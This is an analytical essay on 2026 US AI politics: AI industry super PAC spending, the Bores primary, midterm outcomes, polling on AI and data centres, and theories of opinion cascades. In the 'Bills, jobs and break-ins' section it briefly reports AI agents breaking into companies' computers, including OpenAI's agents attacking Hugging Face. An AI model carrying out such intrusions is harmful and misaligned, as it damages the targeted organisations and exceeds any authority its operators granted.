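The day before the vote, the journalist Kelsey Piper declared in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (2026) that Leading the Future's plan had already failed. She argues that the group copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, without noticing why Fairshake had succeeded. Most voters pay no attention to cryptocurrency, so Fairshake could punish a critic without starting a public argument about it. But Americans are starting to care intensely about AI, she writes, and the attacks on Bores won him support.

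Bores lost the next day. Piper had counted three campaigns by Fairshake as successes because the candidates it opposed lost, and by that measure Leading the Future succeeded too.

Her argument still has some support. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. The table can't confirm this, since its earliest poll dates from February, nearly three months after the network named him. Bores was still at 9% in that poll, so any backlash took time to affect voters. But traders on the prediction market Kalshi raised his chance of winning from 10% in November to 31% on the eve of the vote, while Lasher's rose only from 61% to 68%.

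But Piper may overestimate how much voters cared about AI. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people. AI had risen in importance more than any other issue, but it ranked only 29th out of 39 issues.

Voters also had many other reasons for their choice. Nadler, Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg supported Lasher. West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is "the Fight of Our Time"* (2026) describes the Democratic establishment as mostly behind Lasher, while Bores had strong union backing. Lasher won heavily on the Upper West Side, his home ground, and did better than expected on the Upper East Side, which Bores represents in the Assembly. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) calls the candidates' views on Israel a key focus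 of the race. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) named the West Side, Bloomberg and OpenAI as winners alongside Lasher.

Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters, about 2% of everyone who voted, had chosen him instead. The advertisements could easily have turned that many people against him. The backlash, and the $19 million or more that came with it, could have moved more people toward him. Neither the polls nor the result can show how Bores would have done without the campaign against him, so we can't tell whether it helped or hurt him overall.

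### OpenAI's employees and the network's donors

The race caused trouble for the network among people who work on AI. At a meeting in May, OpenAI employees pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, about OpenAI's relationship with Leading the Future. The company later said that it did not control the network and that no outside political organisation spoke for it, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026).

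Some of the staff then gave their own money to the other side. Fearn, citing a report in WIRED, writes that seven current employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC that aims to counter Leading the Future. One of them, the research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of it. He also gave $200,000 to DREAM NYC and $7,000 to Bores. He said that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

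By the end of June, Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000, roughly a hundredth of the $75.8 million raised by the main Leading the Future super PAC. Most of the employees' money came from one person, so it is weak evidence of how many of them agreed with him. But federal law requires super PACs to publish their donors' names, so these employees opposed their company's president in public. Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, took this as a sign that OpenAI's staff feel able to contradict their leaders. Brockman's politics had not pressured these researchers, at least, into hiding their views.

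NDTV Profit reports that Brockman backed out of his second $25 million gift amid "massive pushback" from employees after the primary. In mid-October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it. His spokesman said he would not give again, and Conway started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. Conway's gift was small, but it went to Think Big, the group that attacked Bores. His departure matters beyond the money because the super PAC needs Democratic allies and he was its one prominent Democrat.

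### An argument or a warning?

Leading the Future might have wanted to persuade voters that states should not regulate AI, to keep Bores out of Congress, or to frighten other politicians who were thinking of regulating the industry.

The advertisements are strong evidence that the campaign was not mainly meant to persuade the public and start a cascade of confidence in AI. Voters who believed the ones about Palantir would have concluded that a technology company helps to deport people and that its former employees deserve suspicion, and those who believed the one from June would have concluded that corporations buy politicians. None of these conclusions would make anyone less afraid of AI, and they might make people trust the industry less.

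The network certainly aimed to keep Bores out of Congress, but it gained little if it only wanted a more agreeable vote in the House. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a halt to building new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. When an interviewer asked Bores to name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed, he couldn't. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you". Bores's explanation, which is plausible but flattering to him, is that the industry feared someone who understood the technology and had already beaten the industry once.

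The network's actions fit an attempt to warn other legislators better than an attempt only to defeat Bores. It announced its target seven months before the vote and then announced a budget, which drew other legislators' attention but hurt its chances of beating Bores by giving him time to raise money and find allies. Bores says the network's founders stated publicly that they wanted to "make an example" of him. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". The early announcement might also have impressed the network's own donors, so it doesn't prove that the network meant to warn legislators.

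It is harder to explain why the network didn't boast after Bores lost, since boasting could have helped it scare other legislators. Vlasto instead issued a general statement about a national framework for AI. Calvin thinks the network knew it hadn't caused the defeat. It may also have seen that boasting would provoke Lasher and further anger OpenAI's staff. Either way, it missed an opportunity, because a defeat can scare politicians who believe the network caused it, even if it didn't. Politicians came to fear Fairshake partly because it helped unseat Sherrod Brown, although Brown, a Democrat in a heavily Republican state, might have lost anyway.

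There is little sign so far that the warning worked. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI bill the White House had blocked, won his state Senate race the same week, after openly criticising AI super PACs. In June, 203 state legislators signed the letter against a federal freeze on state AI laws, though signing a letter with many colleagues takes less courage than sponsoring a bill. Bores claims that Democratic leaders had told candidates in close races to avoid talking about AI. If they did, they may have feared the network, or they may have done so because voters rank AI low among their concerns.

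Fear among legislators would be hard to detect, because a bill that a legislator decides not to write leaves no record. Better evidence would be legislators or their staff admitting that they dropped a proposal, or fewer legislators being willing to be lead sponsors while support among voters held steady. Legislators could also be encouraged by the Bores campaign, since the attacks brought him help worth more than twice what they cost. But Kovacevich doubts that the two sides will fight over a single seat like this again, so the next sponsor of an AI safety law could face the attacks without the help.

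## The November 2026 elections and public opinion about AI

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* reported 54 Democratic seats in the Senate and 259 in the House, and called the result the party's biggest congressional landslide in half a century.

Both AI networks claimed successes. NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed had won, with two races still too close to call. Public First said it had spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. The winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

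### Win rates and safe seats

On these counts, Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time and Public First's won 59%. Leading the Future backed many candidates in seats their party was almost certain to win, so the gap doesn't show which network campaigned better.

Suppose that each network backed eight candidates in close races and only one of the eight won. Suppose also that Leading the Future backed 40 candidates in safe seats, Public First backed nine, and all of these won:

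Leading the Future: (40 + 1) / 48 = 85%

Public First: (9 + 1) / 17 = 59%

The overall rates in this example are real, but the split between safe and competitive races is invented, as is the assumption that the two networks did equally badly in competitive ones. Spending records do show that Leading the Future strongly favoured safe seats. HR NEWS (2026), summarising Sledge, reports that only 31% of the $7.4 million the network had spent on general-election races by 26 October, about $2.3 million, went to competitive ones. Close races usually cost more per candidate, so probably more than 69% of the candidates it supported that autumn were in safe seats.

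Other groups that spend widely also have high win rates. *US midterms 2026* (The New Arab, 2026) cites a count in which 169 of the 185 candidates that pro-Israel committees backed (91%) won.

Competitive races went much worse for the technology industry. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, examined the 12 competitive races in which crypto or AI super PACs had taken a side and the result was known by the next morning. Their side lost nine of them. She counts the two industries together, and the crypto super PAC Fairshake alone spent $166 million, so the result reflects crypto's choices more than AI's.

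Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* lists three Republican losses among Leading the Future's riskier bets: Darline Graham in South Carolina, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana. The network also backed Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat who kept a hotly contested seat in Florida. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, reports that several Republicans supported by Public First lost and that the group had more success with Democrats. One of those Democrats, Rutinel, won a Republican-held seat.

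A count of November winners also leaves out the money's effect on primaries, where both networks spent most of it. Public First spent more than $1.6 million helping Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who narrowly won her primary. If that money decided the primary, it gained Public First an ally in Congress, even though her party was never likely to lose the seat in November.

### Darline Graham and the retreat from close races

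In the general election, Leading the Future put the most money behind Graham, who joined the Senate in July after the death of her brother, Senator Lindsey Graham. Pro-AI groups spent more than three times as much on her as on any other candidate, according to Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* (2026). UA.News puts the total spent on her at $4.8 million, from the network's Republican arm and a newer super PAC called Building the Future, while NDTV Profit reports $4.1 million. Trump had carried South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote.

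Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements calling her "Data Center Darline", as Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) recounts. Another Democratic group told voters that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign". Democrats used the industry's support for Graham as a reason to reject her, whereas Bores had used its attacks on him to raise money in New York. But The Nation's *8 Takeaways From Progressives’ Biggest Night in a Generation* points out that Democrats also won Republican Senate seats in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, all states that Trump had won by double digits. Graham might well have lost even if the AI industry had not supported her.

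Some of the network's losses were in seats it had reason to think safe. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* described Flint's district as reliably Republican when the network announced its support for him.

The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future still had $34 million, so it did not hold back for lack of money. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a left-leaning critic of corporate influence, told MarketWatch that AI had become so unpopular that candidates "don't want" the network's support, according to newmoney. Unpopularity cannot be the whole explanation, because Public First, which was campaigning for the stricter rules most voters say they want, had spent only $1.1 million on the general election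 by 26 October. Public First could have shared the view that UA.News attributes to Leading the Future, that money did more in primaries, where it could make candidates better known and shape their approach to AI.

Leading the Future could not rely on the politicians it helped. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails, which might suit the network, but also said AI could "destroy our kids", which would not. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 of support, was closer to its position and stressed innovation and competitiveness. Donalds's decision is some evidence that the network had not frightened politicians into silence, since he either didn't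 expect it to punish him or was more worried about voters.

### Concern about AI since 2021

Polls are a better guide than election results to whether the accelerationists' beliefs spread, because elections depend on so much besides AI. The most useful polls repeat a question in the same words. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

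| Survey | Sample | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% | 10% |

Nearly all the change came in the first eight months of 2023, when millions of people tried ChatGPT and eminent researchers signed the letter calling for a pause and the statement about extinction. A jump of 14 points could reflect an availability cascade of alarm, but people who had just used a chatbot for the first time also had new evidence of their own, and the polls cannot distinguish between these explanations.

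Concern then stayed at about the same level. Over the next two years e/acc reached its peak and Andreessen published his manifesto, but the share of people who were more excited than concerned did not recover. The small changes after 2023 are within the surveys' margin of error. Accelerationists may have stopped concern from rising further, but there is no sign that they reduced it. They also did not win over either party. Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* (2026) notes that half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited in 2025.

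Most people also want more regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 people in February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. Even among people with a very positive view of AI, 43% said too little and only 4% said too much. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 58% feared that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

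One result in the Annenberg survey is more favourable to Leading the Future. 52% of respondents said the federal government should take the lead in regulating AI, 15% said the states should, and 33% were unsure. But people can want Congress to lead without wanting it to cancel state laws, and people who think the government has done too little probably don't want a minimal federal law.

### How much AI mattered to voters

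In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than it would help. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 56% of voters in the same poll called data centres crucial (23%) or a major factor (33%) in their vote for Congress. Five months earlier, only 4% of voters had chosen AI as their first or second most important issue, according to Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026).

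| Date | Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Echelon Insights | Most important issues, from a list | AI first for 1%, first or second for 4% |
| November | NBC exit poll | Importance of data centres to the vote | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| November | NBC exit poll | AI's effect on society | Two-thirds expect more harm than help |
| November | NBC exit poll | A new data centre in the community | 76% opposed |

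The results are less contradictory than they look, because Echelon made people choose between AI and issues such as the cost of living, while the exit poll let them call any number of issues crucial. Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters in the AP Voter Poll called government corruption crucial. That is over twice the share that NBC found for data centres. Campaigns also talked much more about data centres between June and November.

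News reports differ on whether the 56% refers to data centres alone or to AI as well. The Daily Caller News Foundation says "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres. The difference matters because a voter who is angry about a noisy building nearby may have no opinion on whether AI could escape human control. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also gives a figure of over half, for "AI data centers", but American broadcasters usually share an exit poll, so this may not be independent confirmation. CBS adds that voters who expect more harm than good from AI tend to oppose data centres, though either opinion could have led to the other.

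### Bills, jobs and break-ins

The backlash against data centres began well before AI agents broke into companies' computers in the summer of 2026. The day after the November 2025 state elections, Fortune (2025) reported that the issue had resonated with voters, and in December it linked Democratic victories in Virginia and New Jersey to anger over household bills. About six in ten New Jersey voters called their utility bills a major problem, according to WHYY's *In Election 2025, the economy’s still the main thing* (2025). By May 2026, seven in ten Americans told Gallup they opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

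People's reasons for opposing data centres are more varied than the campaign slogans. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% of respondents and 52% of Republicans opposed data centres. When invited to give reasons, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI or the industry, and 10% utility costs. Rising bills therefore cannot account for most of the opposition, although candidates emphasised them.

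Worry about jobs probably explains some of the wider unease. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent people's fear of being replaced. In an NBC News poll from March, which The Greek Courier (2026) reprinted, voters aged 18 to 34 viewed AI most negatively, with a net rating of minus 44, while men over 50 gave it plus 2. This fits Steinhauser's explanation, since young people have more of their careers ahead of them, but the pollsters did not ask for reasons.

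The break-ins gave people who fear losing control of AI a real event to point to, which they had lacked in 2023. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, and NDTV Profit names "a series of AI-enabled cyber hacks" among the reasons that concern grew during the year. But the Annenberg survey found that most Americans already wanted more regulation months before the attack. The incidents may have strengthened those opinions. To measure the effect, a pollster would need to have asked the same question shortly before July and soon after.

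Data centres are an easier target than software because people can see and hear them. The availability heuristic applies to them better than to any argument about alignment, and politicians took advantage of this. Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, about 17 times what Leading the Future spent against Bores. Judged by the tests for an availability entrepreneur, the campaigns and their allies selected vivid facts and used ridicule to serve an agenda, and many people with no tie to them shared their belief.

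That still doesn't prove a cascade. In *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, argues that many Americans now judge data centres from the experience of living near one. These people have their own evidence and don't need to copy anyone. But most Americans don't live near a data centre, and those of them who would oppose one must rely largely on what others tell them, so an informational cascade could have formed among them.

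It is also unclear how far data centres changed votes. In New Jersey's 2nd district, the Republican Jeff Van Drew won by 17 points in 2024 but lost by three in 2026 after supporting a data centre that hundreds of residents protested against. But he had also pledged his "undying support" to Trump in a year when voters turned against the president. The August survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party and ideology, but some may have opposed data centres because Democratic candidates did. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "AI boosters" on its scorecard, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the Republicans who won were also boosters.

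### Whether messages change minds

Leading the Future's super PACs made little attempt to change what voters believed about AI, and the Los Angeles Times had reported in February that their advertisements might not mention it. Public confidence in AI did not rise, but this is therefore poor evidence of how well a serious persuasion campaign would work.

People's opinions about data centres can shift, at least during a survey. The think tank behind the Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) told voters that modern data centres recycle their water, and net support rose by 31 points. Net support is the share in favour minus the share against, so a person who changes sides moves it twice:

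31 / 2 = 15.5% of respondents

If nobody moved to or from "unsure", about one respondent in six changed sides. That is a large effect for one sentence, but these voters heard a favourable claim in a survey, without the rebuttal they would hear in a real campaign. The result also concerns water, not the safety or regulation of AI.

Build American AI, the nonprofit in Leading the Future's network, tried something similar on television. Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026) found that from early September the group ordered at least $2.5 million of advertisements in Ohio, $1.5 million in Wisconsin and $1.1 million in Kansas. One advertisement credited data centres with more than 95,000 jobs in Ohio. Ohio voters then elected Sherrod Brown, who had attacked his opponent for giving tax breaks to data centres, and many communities in the state voted to restrict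 construction.

The campaign plainly didn't reverse public opinion, but it cost less than 4% of what Democrats and their allies spent nationally on the opposite message. It may have softened some people's opposition without anyone noticing. Researchers could test this by showing the advertisements in some randomly chosen television markets and not in others, then polling both. They would need to ask about AI risk and regulation separately from data centres, because Andreessen and the founders of e/acc set out to change beliefs about risk and regulation.

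### Legislators, officials and investors

The argument against fearing AI has done better among people in power. President Trump wrote in August that communities should refuse data centres only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor". Like Andreessen, he presents a missed benefit as a loss. His administration wants a light national AI law and has pressed states to drop stricter ones. But Trump has other reasons to favour the industry, including its contribution to the stock market, and he may not have needed persuading.

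Other Republicans found that position hard to hold in public. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had called his state the future "epicenter of AI development", then announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. A watchdog found that the state was still issuing some. Abbott may have changed his mind, but announcing a halt while his government still issued permits looks like preference falsification under pressure from voters who disliked AI, and he lost anyway. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicts in a syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit that members of Congress will fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI money.

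Investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, which shows they were confident of profits, but a person can expect a technology to be profitable and still think it dangerous. Their reaction to the election was also about profits. Two days after the vote, a selloff in technology shares cut about $2.5 trillion from the Nasdaq index, according to Hot Air's *The Two Trillion Dollar Question* (2026), and prices partly recovered the next day. Many investors apparently expected Democrats to restrict the industry.

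Democrats have not agreed on how to respond to AI, or even on which problems to solve, writes Rogé Karma of The Atlantic, quoted by Hot Air. Some want data centres to pay for their own electricity, while others want a moratorium. On Newsweek's scorecard, the average Republican and the average Democrat in Congress differ clearly over data centres but hold similar views on AI safety, regulation, jobs and national security. Hostility to data centres may therefore lead to laws about electricity but little change in the rules for AI models.

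Leading the Future can still influence those rules without changing public opinion. In July, AI companies and executives hoped to influence the bills Congress was drafting, according to a CNBC article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office (2026). After the election, Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Democrats, with 54 seats, would need at least six Republican votes, and 41 senators could block a strict law. The same rule hinders the network's main aim, because an ordinary bill to override state AI laws would also need 60 votes.

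## Other explanations of the same conduct

People who campaign against fear of AI may not be trying to start a cascade. They could be manufacturing doubt, as tobacco companies did, or buying influence over legislators. They could also sincerely disagree with people who worry about AI, or be saying publicly what many others already thought. One person can do several of these things at once, so the most useful evidence is what only one explanation predicts.

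### Manufactured doubt

*Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2011) describes a loose group of American scientists with ties to industry and politics who, over four decades, disputed the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, that coal smoke causes acid rain and that CFCs damage the ozone layer. According to an NYU review of the book, the tobacco industry led the way by hiring a public relations firm to challenge the evidence against smoking. A tobacco executive summed up the method in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product." Oreskes and Conway explain, in a passage that appears in the LitCharts study guide, that the strategy relied heavily on scientists because science was its target.

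Legislators will wait for more research if people think the experts disagree about cigarettes, so a sponsor of doubt doesn't need anyone to believe that cigarettes are safe. A merchant of doubt only has to make people less confident, unlike someone who starts a cascade, who has to make them more confident of something. This explanation therefore predicts hired experts, a message of uncertainty and, in the worst cases, sponsors who privately know that the danger is real.

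Hidden sponsorship fits manufactured doubt well, but it also fits the cascade model. Kuran and Sunstein describe advocates who pass carefully chosen information to journalists, and audiences who assume the resulting story came from someone neutral.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, foresaw that doubt about AI might become a political tool. In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), he warned that the profits at stake could pay for large disinformation campaigns about superintelligence, though at the time he saw only hints of this from AI companies. In an earlier paper that year, he explained why such doubt might work even better than it had for the tobacco industry. Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would be catastrophic, so the uncertainty would last, and many of the people who understand the technology best work for companies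 that regulation would restrain.

Baum was right that large sums of money would arrive. In 2018 he observed that sceptics were not running advertising campaigns and mostly did not attack scholars who worried about AI. But in 2023 Andreessen called AI risk a cult, and by June 2026 Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised more than $75 million. Baum also cited a survey of 600 technology entrepreneurs, who held mostly liberal views but opposed regulation, and he suggested that AI companies might take political positions their own engineers rejected. Some OpenAI employees later gave money to oppose the network their company's president funds.

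Baum was less accurate about who would pay and what they would say. He named large corporations such as Google, Facebook and Microsoft as possible sponsors, but a venture capital firm and a few rich individuals supplied most of the disclosed money. The heads of three leading laboratories signed the statement on extinction, and Anthropic helps to fund the other side. This only partly contradicts Baum, who had allowed for companies that express concern in order to look responsible. He also thought the public might play a reduced role because private companies drive the research, but hostile voters became one of the industry's main problems in 2026. He expected that the campaign could be highly effective, but there is little sign that it made Americans less worried. He hedged these forecasts and accepted that the sceptics might turn out to be right.

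Manufactured doubt is a poor description of Andreessen's essays. He signs them and claims certainty, for example that AI "will save the world". Eminent researchers also disagree about AI catastrophe, so he has no settled science to obscure. The influencers' undisclosed paid posts fit the description better, but nobody has established who sponsored most of them.

Advertisements that never mention AI, such as Think Big's attack on Alex Bores over Palantir, are strong evidence against this explanation. The best evidence for it would be a document like the 1969 memo, showing that sponsors privately feared what they dismissed in public, but no such document is known.

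### Money without persuasion

Much political spending has a simpler purpose. The economist Mancur Olson, whose work Kuran and Sunstein cite, explained in the 1960s why small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little. Suppose a safety rule would cost one company $100 million and benefit 100 million people by $3 each. The total benefit would be three times the cost, but the company has a reason to spend millions fighting the rule, while no citizen gains enough to justify an afternoon writing to Congress. The company can win by getting meetings, helping its allies' campaigns and threatening to help their opponents, without changing the public's mind.

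Kuran and Sunstein's own model allows for the influence of money. They compare approval to a subsidy and disapproval to a tax, and observe that a rich person's stated opinion puts more pressure on others because the rich are better able to reward and punish them. A donor's threat is therefore hard to distinguish from the social pressure in a reputational cascade. But in ordinary interest-group politics, each legislator responds to the donor, while in a cascade legislators also respond to one another.

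A threat can turn one into the other. Suppose that a network can afford to attack five legislators, and picks them at random from everyone who sponsors an AI safety bill:

| Legislators still willing to sponsor a bill | Chance that each one faces an attack |
|---|---|
| 50 | 10% |
| 30 | 17% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 5 | 100% |

Each legislator who drops out makes sponsorship more dangerous for the rest, so a fund that could never defeat all 50 might still silence them without changing any of their opinions of AI. The risk to each legislator also falls when more of them act together. When 203 state legislators signed the letter against a federal freeze on state laws, each faced about a 2.5% chance of being attacked by a network that could target only five of them.

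The interest-group explanation predicts that advertisements will be about whatever wins the race, and the campaign against Bores fits this well. It also predicts that legislators would vote differently in a secret ballot. Evidence that they say the same things in private as in public would count against the idea that legislators were keeping quiet because of the money, but the money could still have helped elect people who already agreed with the donors.

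This explanation fits e/acc badly, because its founders had no donations to make and no bill to defeat when they began. It also leaves much of the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* unexplained, since a donor who only wanted access to politicians would have had little reason to publish something that angered so many people. Statements that damage the speaker's reputation or lose him money are evidence that he wants more than a favourable vote. Spending on public persuasion, such as Build American AI's television campaign for data centres, is also evidence of this, although the industry also needs local support to get its buildings approved.

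### Sincere disagreement

Scepticism about powerful AI is older than the industry's political money. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the field's ambitions in 1965, and after two slumps in funding many computer scientists came to distrust grand predictions. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) observes that people who think nobody can build a superintelligence will doubt that it poses a risk. Most of them would still agree that it could do harm if it existed. They may value human survival as much as anyone and disagree only about what engineers can achieve.

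Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to pinpoint these disagreements. They used several AI models to extract 1,943 conclusions, and the premises behind them, from what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026, a period that includes Verdon's and Andreessen's appearances. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. The researchers then paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same subject and looked for premises that contradicted each other. They called a contradiction a "root" if it would remain after the speakers had settled their other differences.

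| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. On existential risk, causes and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements but only 39% of the premises. Values account for a smaller share of the disagreements than of the discussion. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, while Yampolskiy thinks a catastrophic failure would leave no second chance.

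Values and definitions seemed to matter more when guests discussed AI companions, because some doubted that a friendship with a machine could count as human connection. But that sample was small, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The method may have missed some moral conflict, because speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated and the models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues reply that an earlier project also found that opposing experts, who debated for months, differed mainly about causes and forecasts. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. But the speakers were all guests on one podcast, an unusual group that includes few people who write political advertisements.

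Koçak and colleagues make no claim about anyone's motives, and they warn that stated reasons may differ from private ones. A lobbyist could give the same reasons as LeCun without believing any of them. Their findings therefore show that people can disagree sincerely without a clash of morals, but not that any particular speaker is sincere.

A sincere person can still be an availability entrepreneur, since Kuran and Sunstein think that most entrepreneurs more or less believe their own claims. The two explanations differ mainly in what they predict about the audience. People who accept the case against AI fear because they have weighed the reasons should be able to give those reasons and should change their minds when the evidence changes, while people in a cascade should be swayed more by how many others agree.

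When people say something that could hurt their own interests, that is good evidence that they mean it. The early accelerationists risked trouble at work by attacking their employers' caution, though their pseudonyms reduced the risk. On the other side of the debate, Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 while he owned an AI company. Andreessen's essays are weaker evidence of his sincerity, because he stands to profit if people accept them.

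Hidden sponsorship is evidence against sincere disagreement, because people who trust their arguments have less reason to conceal who is paying to spread them. It isn't conclusive, though, since most people discount what an industry spokesman says, and a company with an honest case might hide its name to get a fair hearing.

### Opinions that people had kept quiet

The last explanation comes from Kuran's 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. Andreessen describes it in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Marc Andreessen*), saying that when people hide their opinions, nobody can tell how many others agree until someone speaks out and survives. His rough guess, based on his own circle, is that 20% of people sincerely believe whatever is orthodox at the time, 20% reject it and 60% go along with the first group. He adds that in Silicon Valley the middle 60% "is pivoting in real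 time". His Substack post on availability cascades had left out this half of the theory. But in the interview he was talking about politics and free speech in general.

A small example shows how sudden such a change can be. Suppose ten engineers at a company all privately think it is too cautious about AI. One will say so whatever happens, another will speak once one person has spoken, another once two have, and so on up to an engineer who waits for nine. All ten end up speaking. But if the engineer who was waiting for one person waits for two instead, only the first engineer speaks. A campaign that makes one engineer slightly braver can therefore lead nine more to speak without changing anyone's opinion of the company.

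This is itself a reputational cascade, so a person who deliberately starts one is an availability entrepreneur. Kuran and Sunstein praise such people. They imagine a society where anyone who complains about second-hand smoke seems prissy, and another where people who worry about global warming look like fanatics. In each, someone has to make the complaint respectable before others will admit they share it.

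Unlike the story of Love Canal, this explanation predicts that private opinion already favoured accelerationism and stayed roughly the same while public talk changed. Anonymous surveys of the American public count against this. In every Pew survey since 2021, more people have been concerned about AI than excited. People answering a pollster have little reason to feign concern, so a hidden majority of enthusiasts is unlikely.

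Engineers and investors are a more plausible case, as the pseudonyms of e/acc's founders suggest. Testing the idea would require anonymous surveys of technology workers from before and after 2022. If private opinion changed as much as public talk, persuasion or an informational cascade would be a better explanation.

From the New World's *Progressive “Groups”, AI, and Diminishing Returns* shows how easily people can misapply the idea. The article uses the term "preference cascade" for the moment when everyone realises that others share their low opinion of progressive pressure groups. It also claims that opinion about the limits of AI training "shifted completely" within a week of a Bloomberg report on disappointing results. But people may have changed what they said because they learned something from the report, whereas a release of hidden opinions requires that they already held them.

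The same theory can explain the alarm about AI in 2023. When the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI, it said people could find it difficult to voice such concerns and that it wanted to open up discussion. Some signatories may have been as relieved as the accelerationists were to find that others shared their views.

Andreessen also repeats Kuran's warning that after a shift like this, people falsify their preferences in the other direction and claim to have supported the winning side all along. Some people who put "e/acc" on their profiles may have done the same.

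### Is "availability entrepreneur" only an insult?

A defender of Andreessen could object that the term "availability entrepreneur" lets his critics explain why he says something instead of showing that it is false. People on both sides of the AI debate do this. Andreessen calls safety researchers "paid to be doomers". *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists reasons why AI companies might spread fear, such as burdening their competitors or exciting investors. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* says that having no evidence and no nuance is "extremely convenient" for people who want to attack a new technology. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that stories about superintelligence deliberately serve political purposes, while governments concentrate on speculative future systems. Even if all these accusations are true, AI could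 still be dangerous.

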